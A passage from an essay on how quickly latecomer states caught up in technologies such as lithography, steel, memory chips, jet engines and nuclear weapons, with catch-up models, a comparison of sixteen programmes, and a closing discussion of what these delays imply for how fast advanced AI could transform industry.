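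A large enough group can bring some of its routines with it, which may be why Liang's 200 colleagues mattered. But they joined a company that already had a factory and could buy the same machines they had used before. The ASML veterans have had to find or build nearly everything they need.

### Results to look for

If chip-makers used Aishengna machines for regular production with good yields, that would be strong evidence that missing know-how had delayed China in DUV rather than stopped it. Sales alone would be weaker evidence, because China now requires chip-makers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. Delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027 would also be stronger evidence if they had Chinese lenses, because the supply of salvaged lenses will run out.

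If China produces a working chip with EUV by 2030 and reaches commercial production by the mid-2030s, it will have gone from first prototype to commercial production in roughly half the time ASML took. If commercial production comes around 2043, China will have taken as long as ASML, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of reinvention would predict, but even then it would only have been delayed. The case for a lasting barrier would be strong if, by then, China had the money, the customers and every other part of the machine but still could not make the mirrors.

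Success would not show that documents and salvaged parts are enough, because the project has had people from ASML from early on. The mirrors are a better test, because Reuters mentions no recruits from Zeiss. An institute in Changchun has been working on the optics. If its engineers match Zeiss's mirrors without hiring anyone who has done the work, they will have shown that the know-how can be acquired without the people who had it.

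## Theories of what sets the speed of catch-up

Forecasters disagree about when China will make chips with its own EUV machines, partly because they disagree about how much faster a latecomer can move than the pioneer did. Economists have argued about the speed of catch-up since the 1950s, and the industries already described are a fair test of their theories.

### The advantage of backwardness

Karl Marx thought that an advanced country shows a backward one its own future. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron considered this a half-truth. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that Germany did follow England's earlier path, but that latecomers often industrialised at a different speed because they were late. They could adopt finished technology without paying to invent it, so they could grow in sudden spurts. They usually lacked the private fortunes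 that had paid for English factories, so investment banks filled that role in Germany, and the state filled it in Russia, where even the banks were weak.

South Korean steel fits Gerschenkron's theory well. POSCO bought a mature process, and two governments supplied the money after Western lenders had withdrawn. Meiji cotton fits less well, because the government's mills did badly and a private one, with an engineer trained in England, succeeded. The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM's computers had ample state backing and still arrived years late. A state can make up for a lack of bank finance more easily than a lack of engineering skill, and the theory gives little help in predicting which latecomers will be slow.

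### Social capability

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why a country that is behind should grow faster. When the leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine with the best new one, it gains 20 years of progress. A backward country's 20-year-old machine was already obsolete when it was installed, so the same purchase brings a bigger gain. The gains shrink as the country catches up.

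To test whether countries that start further behind grow faster, Abramovitz compared output per hour in 16 countries in 1870 with their growth up to 1979. The rank correlation was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the countries grew in exactly the reverse order of their starting positions. The correlation was much weaker over some shorter periods, and from 1938 to 1950 the countries that started ahead tended to grow faster. All 16 were industrialised by the end, so the sample leaves out every country that started poor and stayed poor.

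Many countries had stayed poor, so Abramovitz concluded that a country's prospects are best when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". The second condition, which he called social capability, covers education, experience of running large enterprises, financial markets, and openness to new firms. He admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it".

Social capability doesn't explain much if observers can recognise it only once a country has succeeded. South Korea shows how serious this weakness is. Official experts judged the country unready for steel and large-scale shipbuilding in 1969, and for memory chips in 1983. These informed observers were trying to judge something like social capability in advance, and they were wrong each time.

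Abramovitz might have replied that social capability grows with use, because countries change their institutions as they gain experience. South Korea may have been unready in 1969 and become ready by building POSCO. But social capability belongs to a whole country, so it does not by itself explain why countries do well in some industries and badly in others. With much the same system of schools and planners, the Soviet Union flew a copy of the B-29 within two years of Stalin's order but built mainframes seven or eight years behind IBM's.

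### Related knowledge

Absorptive capacity can differ between industries in the same country, so it can explain differences between them that social capability can't. The term comes from Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which is about firms. The paper starts from research on memory, which suggests that people learn new things by linking them to what they already know. In one experiment, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another, Pascal, than if they began with LISP.

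A firm builds up this kind of background as a by-product of its own research and production. Having one expert is not enough, because colleagues need some background themselves to follow the expert's explanations. Hiring also has limits, because new technical staff take a long time to become useful. Much of what they need to know about the firm's routines is itself tacit.

One theory is that firms and industries absorb foreign know-how faster when they already have related skills. Samsung is the clearest example. It had made watch chips for years, while Hyundai had no such experience and took much longer to master memory chips. Stolen documents also raised East German productivity most in the industries that were closest to West Germany's level.

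POSCO is harder to explain, because its founders started with no experience of integrated steelworks. But Japanese engineers taught them, and good teachers can start from what their students already know. Related knowledge probably matters most to latecomers that have to learn without such help.

Cohen and Levinthal also described an extreme case called lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field stops noticing which developments matter, and returning grows more expensive every year. Eventually it may be too far behind to catch up. China's aircraft industry seemed to be locked out after stagnating in the 1960s and 1970s, but it eventually produced a usable modern engine. The argument for lockout rests partly on the assumption that a firm will give up when re-entry costs more than it is likely to earn, but a government can decide to pay anyway.

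### Following a moving frontier

None of these theories gives a number of years, but the model in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) does. The paper begins with the example of American farmers. Better-educated farmers took up new methods earlier because they could tell promising ideas from bad ones, while less educated farmers were wise to wait until a neighbour had succeeded.

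Nelson and Phelps first tried assuming that a follower is always a fixed number of years behind, with fewer years for a better-educated one. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new techniques faster when there is more to gain. In their second model, the follower's level of technology, *A*, rises in proportion to its distance from the frontier, *T*:

d*A*/d*t* = Φ(*T* − *A*)

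Φ is the rate at which the follower absorbs know-how. If Φ is 0.2 and the frontier stands still, the follower closes roughly a fifth of the remaining gap each year. Nelson and Phelps made Φ depend on education, but it can depend on anything that helps a follower learn.

Now let the frontier grow at a steady rate, *g*. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy and grows faster than the frontier. As it gains ground it has less to copy and slows down, until both are growing at the same rate. At that point the follower's yearly progress is *gA*, so:

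*gA* = Φ(*T* − *A*)

*A* / *T* = Φ / (Φ + *g*)

The lag, *L*, is the time since the frontier was at the follower's present level. *L* years ago the frontier was at *T*e^(−*gL*). Setting this equal to *A* gives:

*L* = ln(1 + *g*/Φ) / *g*

The table applies these formulas to an industry that improves by 2 per cent a year and to memory chips, whose capacity has quadrupled about every three years, so their *g* is about 0.46. The Φ value of 0.2 is only illustrative. The lower value, 0.04, is loosely based on *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, which found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4 per cent a year.

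| Φ | *g* | Follower's level, as a share of the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 91% | 4.8 years |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% | 20.3 years |
| 0.04 | 0.46 | 8% | 5.5 years |

With Φ at 0.2, the same follower has a shorter lag in memory chips than in the slow industry but a far worse product. The leader in memory chips advances most of a generation during the follower's 2.6-year lag, whereas the leader in the slow industry, improving at 2 per cent a year, gains only about 10 per cent during the 4.8-year lag there. A lag of about five years can therefore leave a follower almost level or far behind, depending on the industry. By this arithmetic, the Soviet lag of three to five years in memory chips in 1985 meant chips with between a quarter and a tenth of the leaders' capacity. The C919 came 34 years after the first A320, yet airlines fly the C919 every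 day.

The model also doesn't explain how Samsung, POSCO and the Japanese memory makers reached the frontier, because in it a follower never catches up while the frontier keeps moving. Nelson and Phelps assumed that the frontier advances by itself and that followers only copy. Samsung's lag shrank from about four years to nothing in a decade, so it must have become a much faster learner or stopped being just a follower. It probably did both, since by 1994 it was releasing new generations of chips as early as anyone.

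The assumption that a wider gap always speeds up learning is more doubtful. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that a gap beyond some point slows learning down, and the East German results point the same way. *Catching Up and Falling Behind* (2012) presents a model that allows for this. In the model, a developing economy combines foreign technology with skills it has to build up at home. It either keeps pace with the frontier or sinks to a low level that no longer depends on how far the frontier has moved, depending on its policies and starting point.

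### Lags measured over two centuries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn estimated adoption lags directly for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They found that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention.

Comin and Hobijn had no records of when most technologies arrived in each country, so they inferred the dates from the later growth in use. Growth tends to be rapid at first and then slow, so a steep curve suggests a recent arrival. Their 2008 draft, which put the average lag between invention and adoption at 47 years, dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method is fragile. For nearly a third of the combinations of country and technology, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention, and they had to discard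 those results.

Newer technologies spread faster. For each decade later that a technology was invented, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter, a trend that began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper. The average lag ranged from 117 years for cotton spindles, which the paper dates to 1779, to two years for 4G mobile networks.

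These lags are much longer than most others in this history, largely because they start at the date of invention, whether or not a country was trying to adopt the technology. Japan's first mechanised cotton mill opened in 1867, which was 88 years after the date Fink and colleagues give for spindles. Japan was largely closed to foreigners for most of that time. When Shibusawa later wanted a good mill, it took him about four years to get one.

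Most of the figures also measure the use of a technology, which is usually easier than manufacturing it. A country can cover its cities with 4G using imported equipment that nobody there could build. The date a technology arrives also doesn't show how widely it is used afterward. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but poor countries fell further behind in how intensively they used the technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use a typical technology about half as intensively as advanced ones. As with memory chips, a large gap remains even though the lag has become short.

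### Has complexity ended easy imitation?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think the advantage of backwardness has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. They accept that it once existed, because an imitator saved the cost of research, avoided the pioneer's dead ends and could spend the savings on improvements. Japan's navy relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts.

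"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" argues that growing complexity has made weapons harder to imitate. It puts the number of components in a combat aircraft at hundreds in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new component may interfere with many others, so possible faults increase faster than the number of components. Software makes imitation harder still, because an engineer can't see how it works by looking at the hardware. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 has 5.6 million.

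An imitator therefore needs much more absorptive capacity than before, and ordinary industry no longer supplies it. Car factories could switch to making aircraft in the First World War because the two industries used similar tools and skills. Few civilian factories work to the standards a stealth aircraft requires. Radar can detect such an aircraft more easily if just three screw heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Designers also settle thousands of trade-offs by judgement and testing, and much of what they learn stays with the teams that did the work.

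The growth in software is stronger evidence than the growth in parts that aircraft have become harder to copy. The B-29 had no software, but in 1944 it already had about 105,000 parts, more than Gilli and Gilli's figures for the 1950s would suggest. Although people may count parts differently, on these numbers the F-35's generation has only about three times as many as the B-29, which Tupolev copied for the Soviet Union in two years.

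Japan's F-2 fighter is better evidence. Japan was a leader in electronics in the 1980s and 1990s and had worked with American arms makers for decades. The F-2 was based on the American F-16, but Gilli and Gilli quote a judgement that it was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Japan built fewer than 100, which would have made each one expensive in any case.

### The *Dreadnought* and the J-20

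Gilli and Gilli's main test compares Germany before the First World War with China today. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain laid down on 2 October 1905, matched the long-range firepower of almost any two ships afloat, according to Naval Gazing. Abbatiello (2016) notes in *Dreadnought, HMS* that by 1914 all the major navies measured their strength in ships of this type. Germany laid down its first dreadnoughts, the Nassau class, in 1907.

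Germany built an equivalent to the British ship in about two years but still trailed an advancing frontier, much as the Nelson–Phelps model predicts. Ross (2004), in *Dreadnought*, lists twelve 11-inch guns for the *Nassau* against ten 12-inch guns for the British ship, and observes that British ships kept the heavier guns. By 1912 Britain had moved on to 15-inch guns.

Gilli and Gilli's modern case is China's J-20 stealth fighter. They chose China because, if imitation is simple, it should have been simple for a country with foreign investment, open trade and a huge programme of cyber-espionage. The J-20 was meant to match the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. The J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years later, a lag several times Germany's.

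It is less clear whether imitation saved China any time. Gilli and Gilli trace the Chinese effort from 1991, 26 years before the aircraft entered service. The United States began defining what became the F-22 in 1981 and took 24 years. China was no faster, but its aircraft industry in 1991 was far less advanced than America's had been in 1981 and had much less money, so taking about as long was an achievement.

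Different starting points also weaken the comparison with Germany. In 1905 German shipyards were already building modern battleships, and only the *Dreadnought*'s design was new to them. China had to learn to make modern fighters of any kind before it could make a stealthy one. So some of the difference between Germany's two years and China's 12 would exist even if aircraft were no more complex than battleships.

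In 2019 Mauro Gilli told the journalist Gady that the objection he heard most often from political scientists was that a country with the will to catch up will find a way. He replied that experience takes a long time to acquire however much a country wants it, and noted that China's most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests after more than $20 billion of investment in a decade. He added that imitation had become much harder but not impossible.

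By 2026 the J-20 had been in service for nine years, and new ones probably had Chinese engines. China showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in November 2024, and two tailless prototypes of a newer generation appeared in flight a month later. Outsiders cannot measure how well any of these aircraft avoid radar detection, and a flying prototype is only a first working unit. The evidence still supports Gilli and Gilli's claim that catching up in fighters takes decades, but it counts against their forecast that American superiority was safe from imitation for the foreseeable future.

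According to The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley raised another difficulty, that China may have been behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. France and Britain have designed fighters for much longer than China has, yet neither has put a stealth fighter of its own design into service. If experience were the main requirement, they should have done so first. They spent far less than China on the attempt, so resolve and money must still matter a good deal, even in a field where Gilli and Gilli think political scientists overrate them.

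## What the delays were made of

Experience, money and resolve all affected how quickly states caught up. Measuring how much of a barrier tacit knowledge was requires separating the delays it caused from those with other causes, and the dates are the obvious place to start.

### Sixteen programmes compared

| Programme | Start | First working unit | Volume production | Parity | What the latecomer knew | How know-how arrived | Main hold-up |
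|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cotton | 1865 | 1867 | about 1890 | unclear | no mechanised spinning | British machines, books, later trained engineers | untrained advisers |
| Stalingrad tractors | 1929 | 1930 | after 1930 | unclear | no comparable factory | American designs and specialists | missing machines, bad steel |
| B-29 copy (Tu-4) | 1945 | 1947 | 1949 | never | aircraft and engines made under licence | three finished aircraft | materials, reliability |
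| Nene copy (RD-45, VK-1) | 1946 | by mid-1948 | 1949 | about 1951 | piston engines, German jets | purchased engines | blade alloy |
| Tu-144 airliner | 1963 | 1968 | never | never | slower jets | own research, stolen documents | engines, cracks, haste |
| Ryad computers | 1967–69 | by 1973 | mid-1970s | not by 1985 | own computers | IBM machines and documents | components, software |
| POSCO steel | 1968 | 1973 | 1974 | by 2010 | no integrated steelworks | Japanese training and advisers | finance |
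| Japanese memory chips | 1970–73 | 1973 | by 1978 | about 1979 | computers, consumer electronics | American licences, own research | new American generations |
| Hyundai ships | 1971 | 1974 | about 1976 | 1993–2000 | construction | Scottish drawings and training | finance, inexperience |
| Taiwanese chips | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | late 2010s | packaging of imported chips | training at RCA | old process, small budget |
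| Samsung memory chips | 1983 | 1983 | 1984 | 1991–94 | watch chips | licences, hired engineers | losses, moving frontier |
| WS-10 engine | about 1987 | by about 2002 | early 2010s | not by 2021 | 1950s Soviet designs | finished foreign engines | reliability |
| Chinese fast trains | 2004 | by 2007 | by 2010 | about 2017 | decades of train-building | contracts with foreign makers | withheld design data |
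| C919 airliner | 2008 | 2017 | below plan in 2026 | not by late 2026 | one smaller jet | foreign suppliers | proof of safety, foreign parts |
| Chinese immersion DUV | 2002 or 2022 | by 2025 | not by late 2026 | not by late 2026 | chip-making on foreign machines | foreign machines and parts | lenses, few customers |
| Chinese EUV | 2015–21 | 2025, light only | not by late 2026 | not by late 2026 | chip-making on foreign machines | former ASML engineers, salvaged parts | mirrors |

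In nine of the 16 programmes, the latecomer had a working version within about three years. Parity took much longer. Seven programmes had reached it. The Soviet jet engine was the fastest, at about five years, while Taiwanese chips took about four decades.

Latecomers usually reached volume production quickly if they had either a willing teacher or long experience with something similar. Samsung, POSCO, Hyundai's shipyard and Taiwan's research institute had teachers and took about two to six years. Soviet engineers copied the B-29 and the Nene in three or four years with hardly any teaching, but they already knew similar aircraft and engines. China's engine institute at Shenyang had neither and took about 25 years.

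Some programmes don't fit this pattern. Meiji Japan could buy machines and advice, yet it took 25 years to replace imported yarn, largely because the government relied on people who had never worked in a mill. The Stalingrad plant had American specialists but no machines for them to run. COMAC had helpful suppliers and an earlier jet of its own, but its C919 was still far below planned output after 18 years. Ryad's designers had built computers for years but could not get enough parts.

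Sixteen hand-picked programmes can suggest a pattern but not prove it. Several of the slow programmes are also recent, so growing complexity, which Gilli and Gilli blame, would explain part of the pattern. The main evidence against that explanation is China's high-speed train programme, which was recent but quick.

Hall and Johnson (1970), in *Transfers of United States Aerospace Technology to Japan*, gave one reason that related experience helps so much. They distinguished an industry's general skills from knowledge of one product and from abilities peculiar to one firm. They expected general skills to cost the most to transfer, because a newcomer needs a broad education in how the industry works, whereas much of the knowledge about one product is already in drawings and tools. Tupolev's engineers had the general skills and lacked the details of one bomber, while Shenyang's engineers lacked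 many of the general skills of modern engine-making.

Japan's postwar aircraft industry fits this view. The Allies banned it until April 1952, when Japan had almost no working aircraft factories. Yet from 1957 Japan built 100 to 230 aircraft a year, most of them American designs made under licence. Japan had been a major aircraft producer during the war, so some general skill had probably survived.

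### Three kinds of delay

A delay is cognitive while people are finding out what to do or training others to do it. It is physical while they are building plant, making materials, running trials or accumulating test hours. It is institutional while they wait for finance, permission, certification or customers, or while bad incentives lead them to waste effort.

These delays can be told apart by asking what single change, made on the day the programme began, would have brought the finish forward. If an experienced engineer with a complete set of notes would have done so, the delay was cognitive. If the programme needed more equipment, or more time to run what it had, the delay was physical. If a different rule or a willing lender would have been enough, the delay was institutional. The answer is firm when a real event made nearly that change, and uncertain when the change is only hypothetical.

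A lack of knowledge delayed the Meiji cotton industry. The Osaka mill had no more protection from imports than the government's mills, but it had a trained engineer and made a profit. Better knowledge would clearly have shortened the lost decade, but it is uncertain by how many years, because the Osaka mill also had far more capital.

At **Stalingrad**, American specialists sat idle, which is firm evidence that the delay of the first months was physical. The deeper cause was institutional, because the Politburo decided to open the plant early. But a more sensible timetable would mainly have delayed the opening, and it is uncertain how much sooner the plant would have produced usable tractors.

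**POSCO** waited for money. Western lenders withdrew, Japan stepped in, and construction followed, so it is firm that the wait was institutional.

The **WS-10** would probably have entered service sooner with any one of three changes: a foreign manufacturer's process records, more test engines, or a ban on buying Russian engines. No historical case shows the effect of one of these changes alone, so any division of the 25 years among the three causes is uncertain.

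### Why the parts do not add up

POSCO took 62 months from its founding to its first iron. It lacked secure finance for the first 20. Its engineers needed the first 15 to learn enough to produce a sound plan, and they did this during the wait for money. The remaining 42 months went on preparing the site and building. If construction could start once POSCO had both the money and the plan, the total was:

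*T* = max(*F*, *L*) + *B* = max(20, 15) + 42 = 62 months

*F* is the wait for finance, *L* the time spent learning and *B* the time spent building. Adding the three gives 77 months, 15 more than the project took. If the engineers had known everything from the start, POSCO would have saved no time, because it would still have been waiting for money. Immediate finance would have saved only five months, because there was no sound plan to spend it on. Both changes together would have saved 20 months. A delay therefore doesn't postpone completion if something slower is happening at the same time. The completion date depends only on the slowest chain of steps, which engineers call the critical path.

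The parts also overlap because people can learn some things only by running the plant. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) describes machines that worked very well in the development laboratory but failed when first installed in a factory. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that different settings contain different clues to what is wrong with a machine. An engineer may have to go to the factory and wait for the machine to fail there before they can understand the fault.

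A turbine blade that cracks only after 900 hours of running causes a delay that is both cognitive and physical. A latecomer may learn about the crack in an afternoon if it can read the original manufacturer's test records, but otherwise it has to run the engine to find out, however clever its engineers are.

### Attempts to measure the parts

The closest published measurements cover single factories and firms. The most complete covers the Liberty ships, 2,580 nearly identical cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. At Calship in Los Angeles, one of the largest yards, the first ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour, and the last took 48 days and 475,000 hours. Economists had long treated such gains as the best evidence of learning by doing, or improvement through practice.

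Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the yard's records and credited most of the gain to equipment. Calship had started building ships while the yard itself was unfinished. Thompson attributed the whole improvement over the first 20 ships, a 45 per cent cut in hours, to the completion of the yard. For later ships, he estimated:

log(hours per ship) = *a* − 1.6 × log(capital) + 0.6 × log(employment)

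He adjusted the hours for quality because ships built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to crack. Over a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures. Cranes, welding equipment and other investment explained most of the remaining reduction in hours. On average, about 5 per cent of the reduction remained unexplained, so experience could have accounted for almost none of it.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The equation implies that 1 per cent more capital saved 1.6 per cent of the labour, a suspiciously large return. Thompson also found that capital rose closely in step with the number of ships built, so the savings attributed to cranes may have come from practice. He made a weaker claim in the version he published in 2001. Still, the records show that new machinery can account for part of a steep learning curve.

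Chip factories give some idea of how long construction alone takes. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) found that 635 new plants between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan averaged 584 days and the Americas 736. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, and lost know-how is unlikely to be the reason. VerWey attributes part of the difference to permits, but his count leaves out permits obtained before construction, so it doesn't capture their full effect. More complicated factories may also explain some of the rise, though Taiwan, which was building the most advanced ones, averaged only 642 days in the 2010s.

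Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* compares imitators with innovators for 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitators took about 70 per cent as long as the innovator and spent about 65 per cent as much. But in about half the cases, they took either less than 40 per cent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that was not in its patents. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only about 11 per cent.

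On these figures, tacit knowledge can cancel the whole advantage of coming second, but usually doesn't. But the imitators were major firms in the same industries, so a state with no such firms should expect to do worse. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the figures for those are the innovators' own estimates.

Firms also differ in how much time they save by using outside technology. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that Japanese firms developed new products in about 25 per cent less time when they based them on outside technology rather than their own, while American firms saved almost no time.

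| Stage | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Applied research | 14% | 18% |
| Product specifications | 7% | 8% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 16% | 17% |
| Tooling, equipment and facilities | 44% | 23% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 10% | 17% |
| Marketing start-up | 8% | 17% |

Research and specifications, the most purely cognitive stages, made up about a fifth of the cost in Japan and a quarter in the United States. Costs are only a rough guide to time, because an expensive machine may arrive quickly and a cheap test may take months. Prototypes and start-up also involve a lot of learning.

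Teece (2008), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on 20 projects to set up factories abroad with American technology and found that finishing sooner cost more. Spending more could therefore have reduced some of the delay in such projects. But these projects had experienced teachers, so the result doesn't show that a latecomer without any could have saved as much time by spending more.

### The programmes that failed

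Historians write about POSCO and Samsung because they succeeded. Programmes that produced nothing leave less to write about, and their governments have little reason to publicise them. States also tend to choose industries they expect to master, so they may never attempt the hardest ones. Both kinds of selection make tacit knowledge look like a weaker barrier than it is. States are not always so cautious, though, since South Korea entered steel, shipbuilding and memory chips after experts had advised against all three. Unfinished programmes have the opposite effect, because the C919 and the lithography machines have not reached parity but may only need more time.

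The record of attempts is closest to complete for nuclear weapons. Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, counted 17 states that had made a dedicated effort to build one. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Even here, an earlier dataset had left out a failure. It classed Yugoslavia's project as merely exploratory, apparently because the project failed, and Hymans had to put it back.

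The science of the bomb became public over this period, so a lack of codified knowledge cannot explain why later projects did worse. Poverty cannot explain it either, since the states that failed were richer per head, on average, than those that succeeded. Hymans blames management in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*. He argues that the early nuclear powers let scientists and engineers run their own work, while leaders in many later states interfered in technical decisions and promoted flatterers.

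His averages should be treated with some caution, because the 17-year figure for the three later successes combines about 5 years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea. Foreign attacks also cut short Iraq's and Syria's efforts. And most of the early nuclear powers were major industrial countries, whose factories could supply skills that a newcomer with one research reactor did not have. A lack of general industrial know-how could therefore explain the slowdown about as well as bad management could.

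Iraq is the clearest example of a state spending heavily and failing. Its nuclear weapons programme began in earnest after Israel bombed its half-built reactor in 1981, and spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade without producing any highly enriched uranium. Robert Kelley, a former international inspector, called the project "a spectacular failure". According to Hymans, the scientists started out enthusiastic, but Saddam Hussein's government distrusted them, set them against one another and left the project dependent on unreliable foreign suppliers. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months from uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied earlier. This avoided the slowest physical step, but the engineers still ran into technical problems. They had so little time that it is uncertain whether a lack of know-how would have delayed them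 for long.

A Carnegie Endowment review (2013) recounts that Tito ordered Yugoslavia's generals to produce a nuclear bomb after India's 1974 test, and that they never did. Hymans again found that mismanagement caused the failure.

His counterexample is China, which was poor and isolated but tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. The project's head, Nie Rongzhen, put expertise above political loyalty. China had also received Soviet help until the two countries fell out, so Nie's management was not the only reason for the speed. China's nuclear submarine project, under way in the same years, was still unfinished when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. The campaign badly disrupted the work by sending leading scientists and engineers to places such as pig farms. This delay was clearly institutional, because the engineers lost the time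 to politics rather than to gaps in their knowledge.

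## What the delays imply for AI

States usually built a first working unit within a few years of starting, and those with a willing teacher or related experience usually reached volume production within about six years. Missing know-how accounts for only part of that time. If a very capable AI could learn at least as fast as a state's engineers, tacit knowledge alone would delay it by years at most, not generations.

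The history supports the claim about states fairly well, despite exceptions such as China's WS-10 engine and Iraq's failed bomb programme. The length of the delay also depends on what the AI is used for. Building a single weapon requires only a first working unit, whereas replacing much of the world's industry requires volume production at good yields. Tacit knowledge may therefore give the least protection against some of the most dangerous uses.

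The step from states to AI is harder to defend, and people who have thought about it disagree by decades.

### The case for slow change

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (October 2025), argued that a lack of intelligence is not what limits economic growth. Growth depends on making real objects, and large economies growing at 10 per cent a year would soon run short of land, water and energy. Designers also have to try an idea, watch it fail and change it, and Fukuyama thinks simulation could not replace this process, however intelligent the designer. In his last example, which is political, engineers already know what a good city water system looks like, but many poor cities lack one because residents will not pay for it, unions fear for jobs, and armed gangs profit from reselling water.

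The water example is convincing, but it describes an institutional delay and has little to do with tacit knowledge. Fukuyama's claim about simulation is too strong. Tupolev's engineers calculated how thick each piece of the bomber's skin had to be, and did not need to build and break trial aircraft to find out. A turbine blade that cracks only after 900 hours of running is better evidence for his view.

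The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their paper, distinguishes between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and people adopting those products. Electric power hardly affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Productivity rose when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

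Their other main example compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because safety limited how much driving the engineers could risk at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, so AI products may have to learn each industry, or even each organisation, separately. Faster progress in AI methods would not change this. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

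Much of this evidence concerns how long whole economies take to use a technology. The catch-up programmes show that one determined organisation can move much faster. Shibusawa had a good cotton mill about four years after he began planning, but the rest of the Japanese industry needed another 15 years to close the productivity gap. A government in a hurry would not have to wait for every firm to adopt AI. The decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect are therefore a better guide to when AI will raise living standards than to when somebody will first use it to make something dangerous.

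Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes an argument closer to Polanyi's. Skill comes from practice, but for most jobs the written record consists of descriptions and advice rather than examples of anyone doing the work. Training an AI on this is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed does not think simulation can fill the gap, because much of the information the AI needs does not exist until somebody puts it to work and sees how customers and machines respond. For instance, he doubts that an AI could design a superior drone without seeing its first prototypes crash.

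The laboratories that could not build a working laser from published articles fit Reed's argument well. But his argument is about where an AI must learn, and does not include an estimate of how many years that would take. Samsung's factory went from its first chips to good yields in months, and Reed himself says the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years.

### The case for fast change

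Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that this would take at least 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

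MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research needs experiments and equipment as well as thinking. They allow for this by multiplying the required increase in effort by ten. They also argue that AI could reuse old data, run simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour designing the most useful experiments. Even if some fields stalled, others could advance enough to amount to a century of progress.

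That last reply does not apply to factories, because a century's progress in mathematics and computer science would leave a steelworks much as it was. The economist Noah Smith observed on his blog Noahpinion that by 2026 AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier. The tenfold allowance also assumes that more thought can make up for scarce experiments. If a test has to run for 900 hours, a million times as much thought may reveal a way to avoid it but can't shorten it.

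Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, adding machines is of limited use without more workers to run them. If AI could do all human work, including physical work through robots, the economy could build its own workers. Binder calculated that output could then double about once a year with the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

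Binder also asked how fast the economy could grow with better technology. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, he designed a minimal solar power system and estimated its energy payback time, *P*, which is how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. If the system puts all its energy into building copies of itself, its doubling time cannot be shorter than:

doubling time = *P* × ln 2

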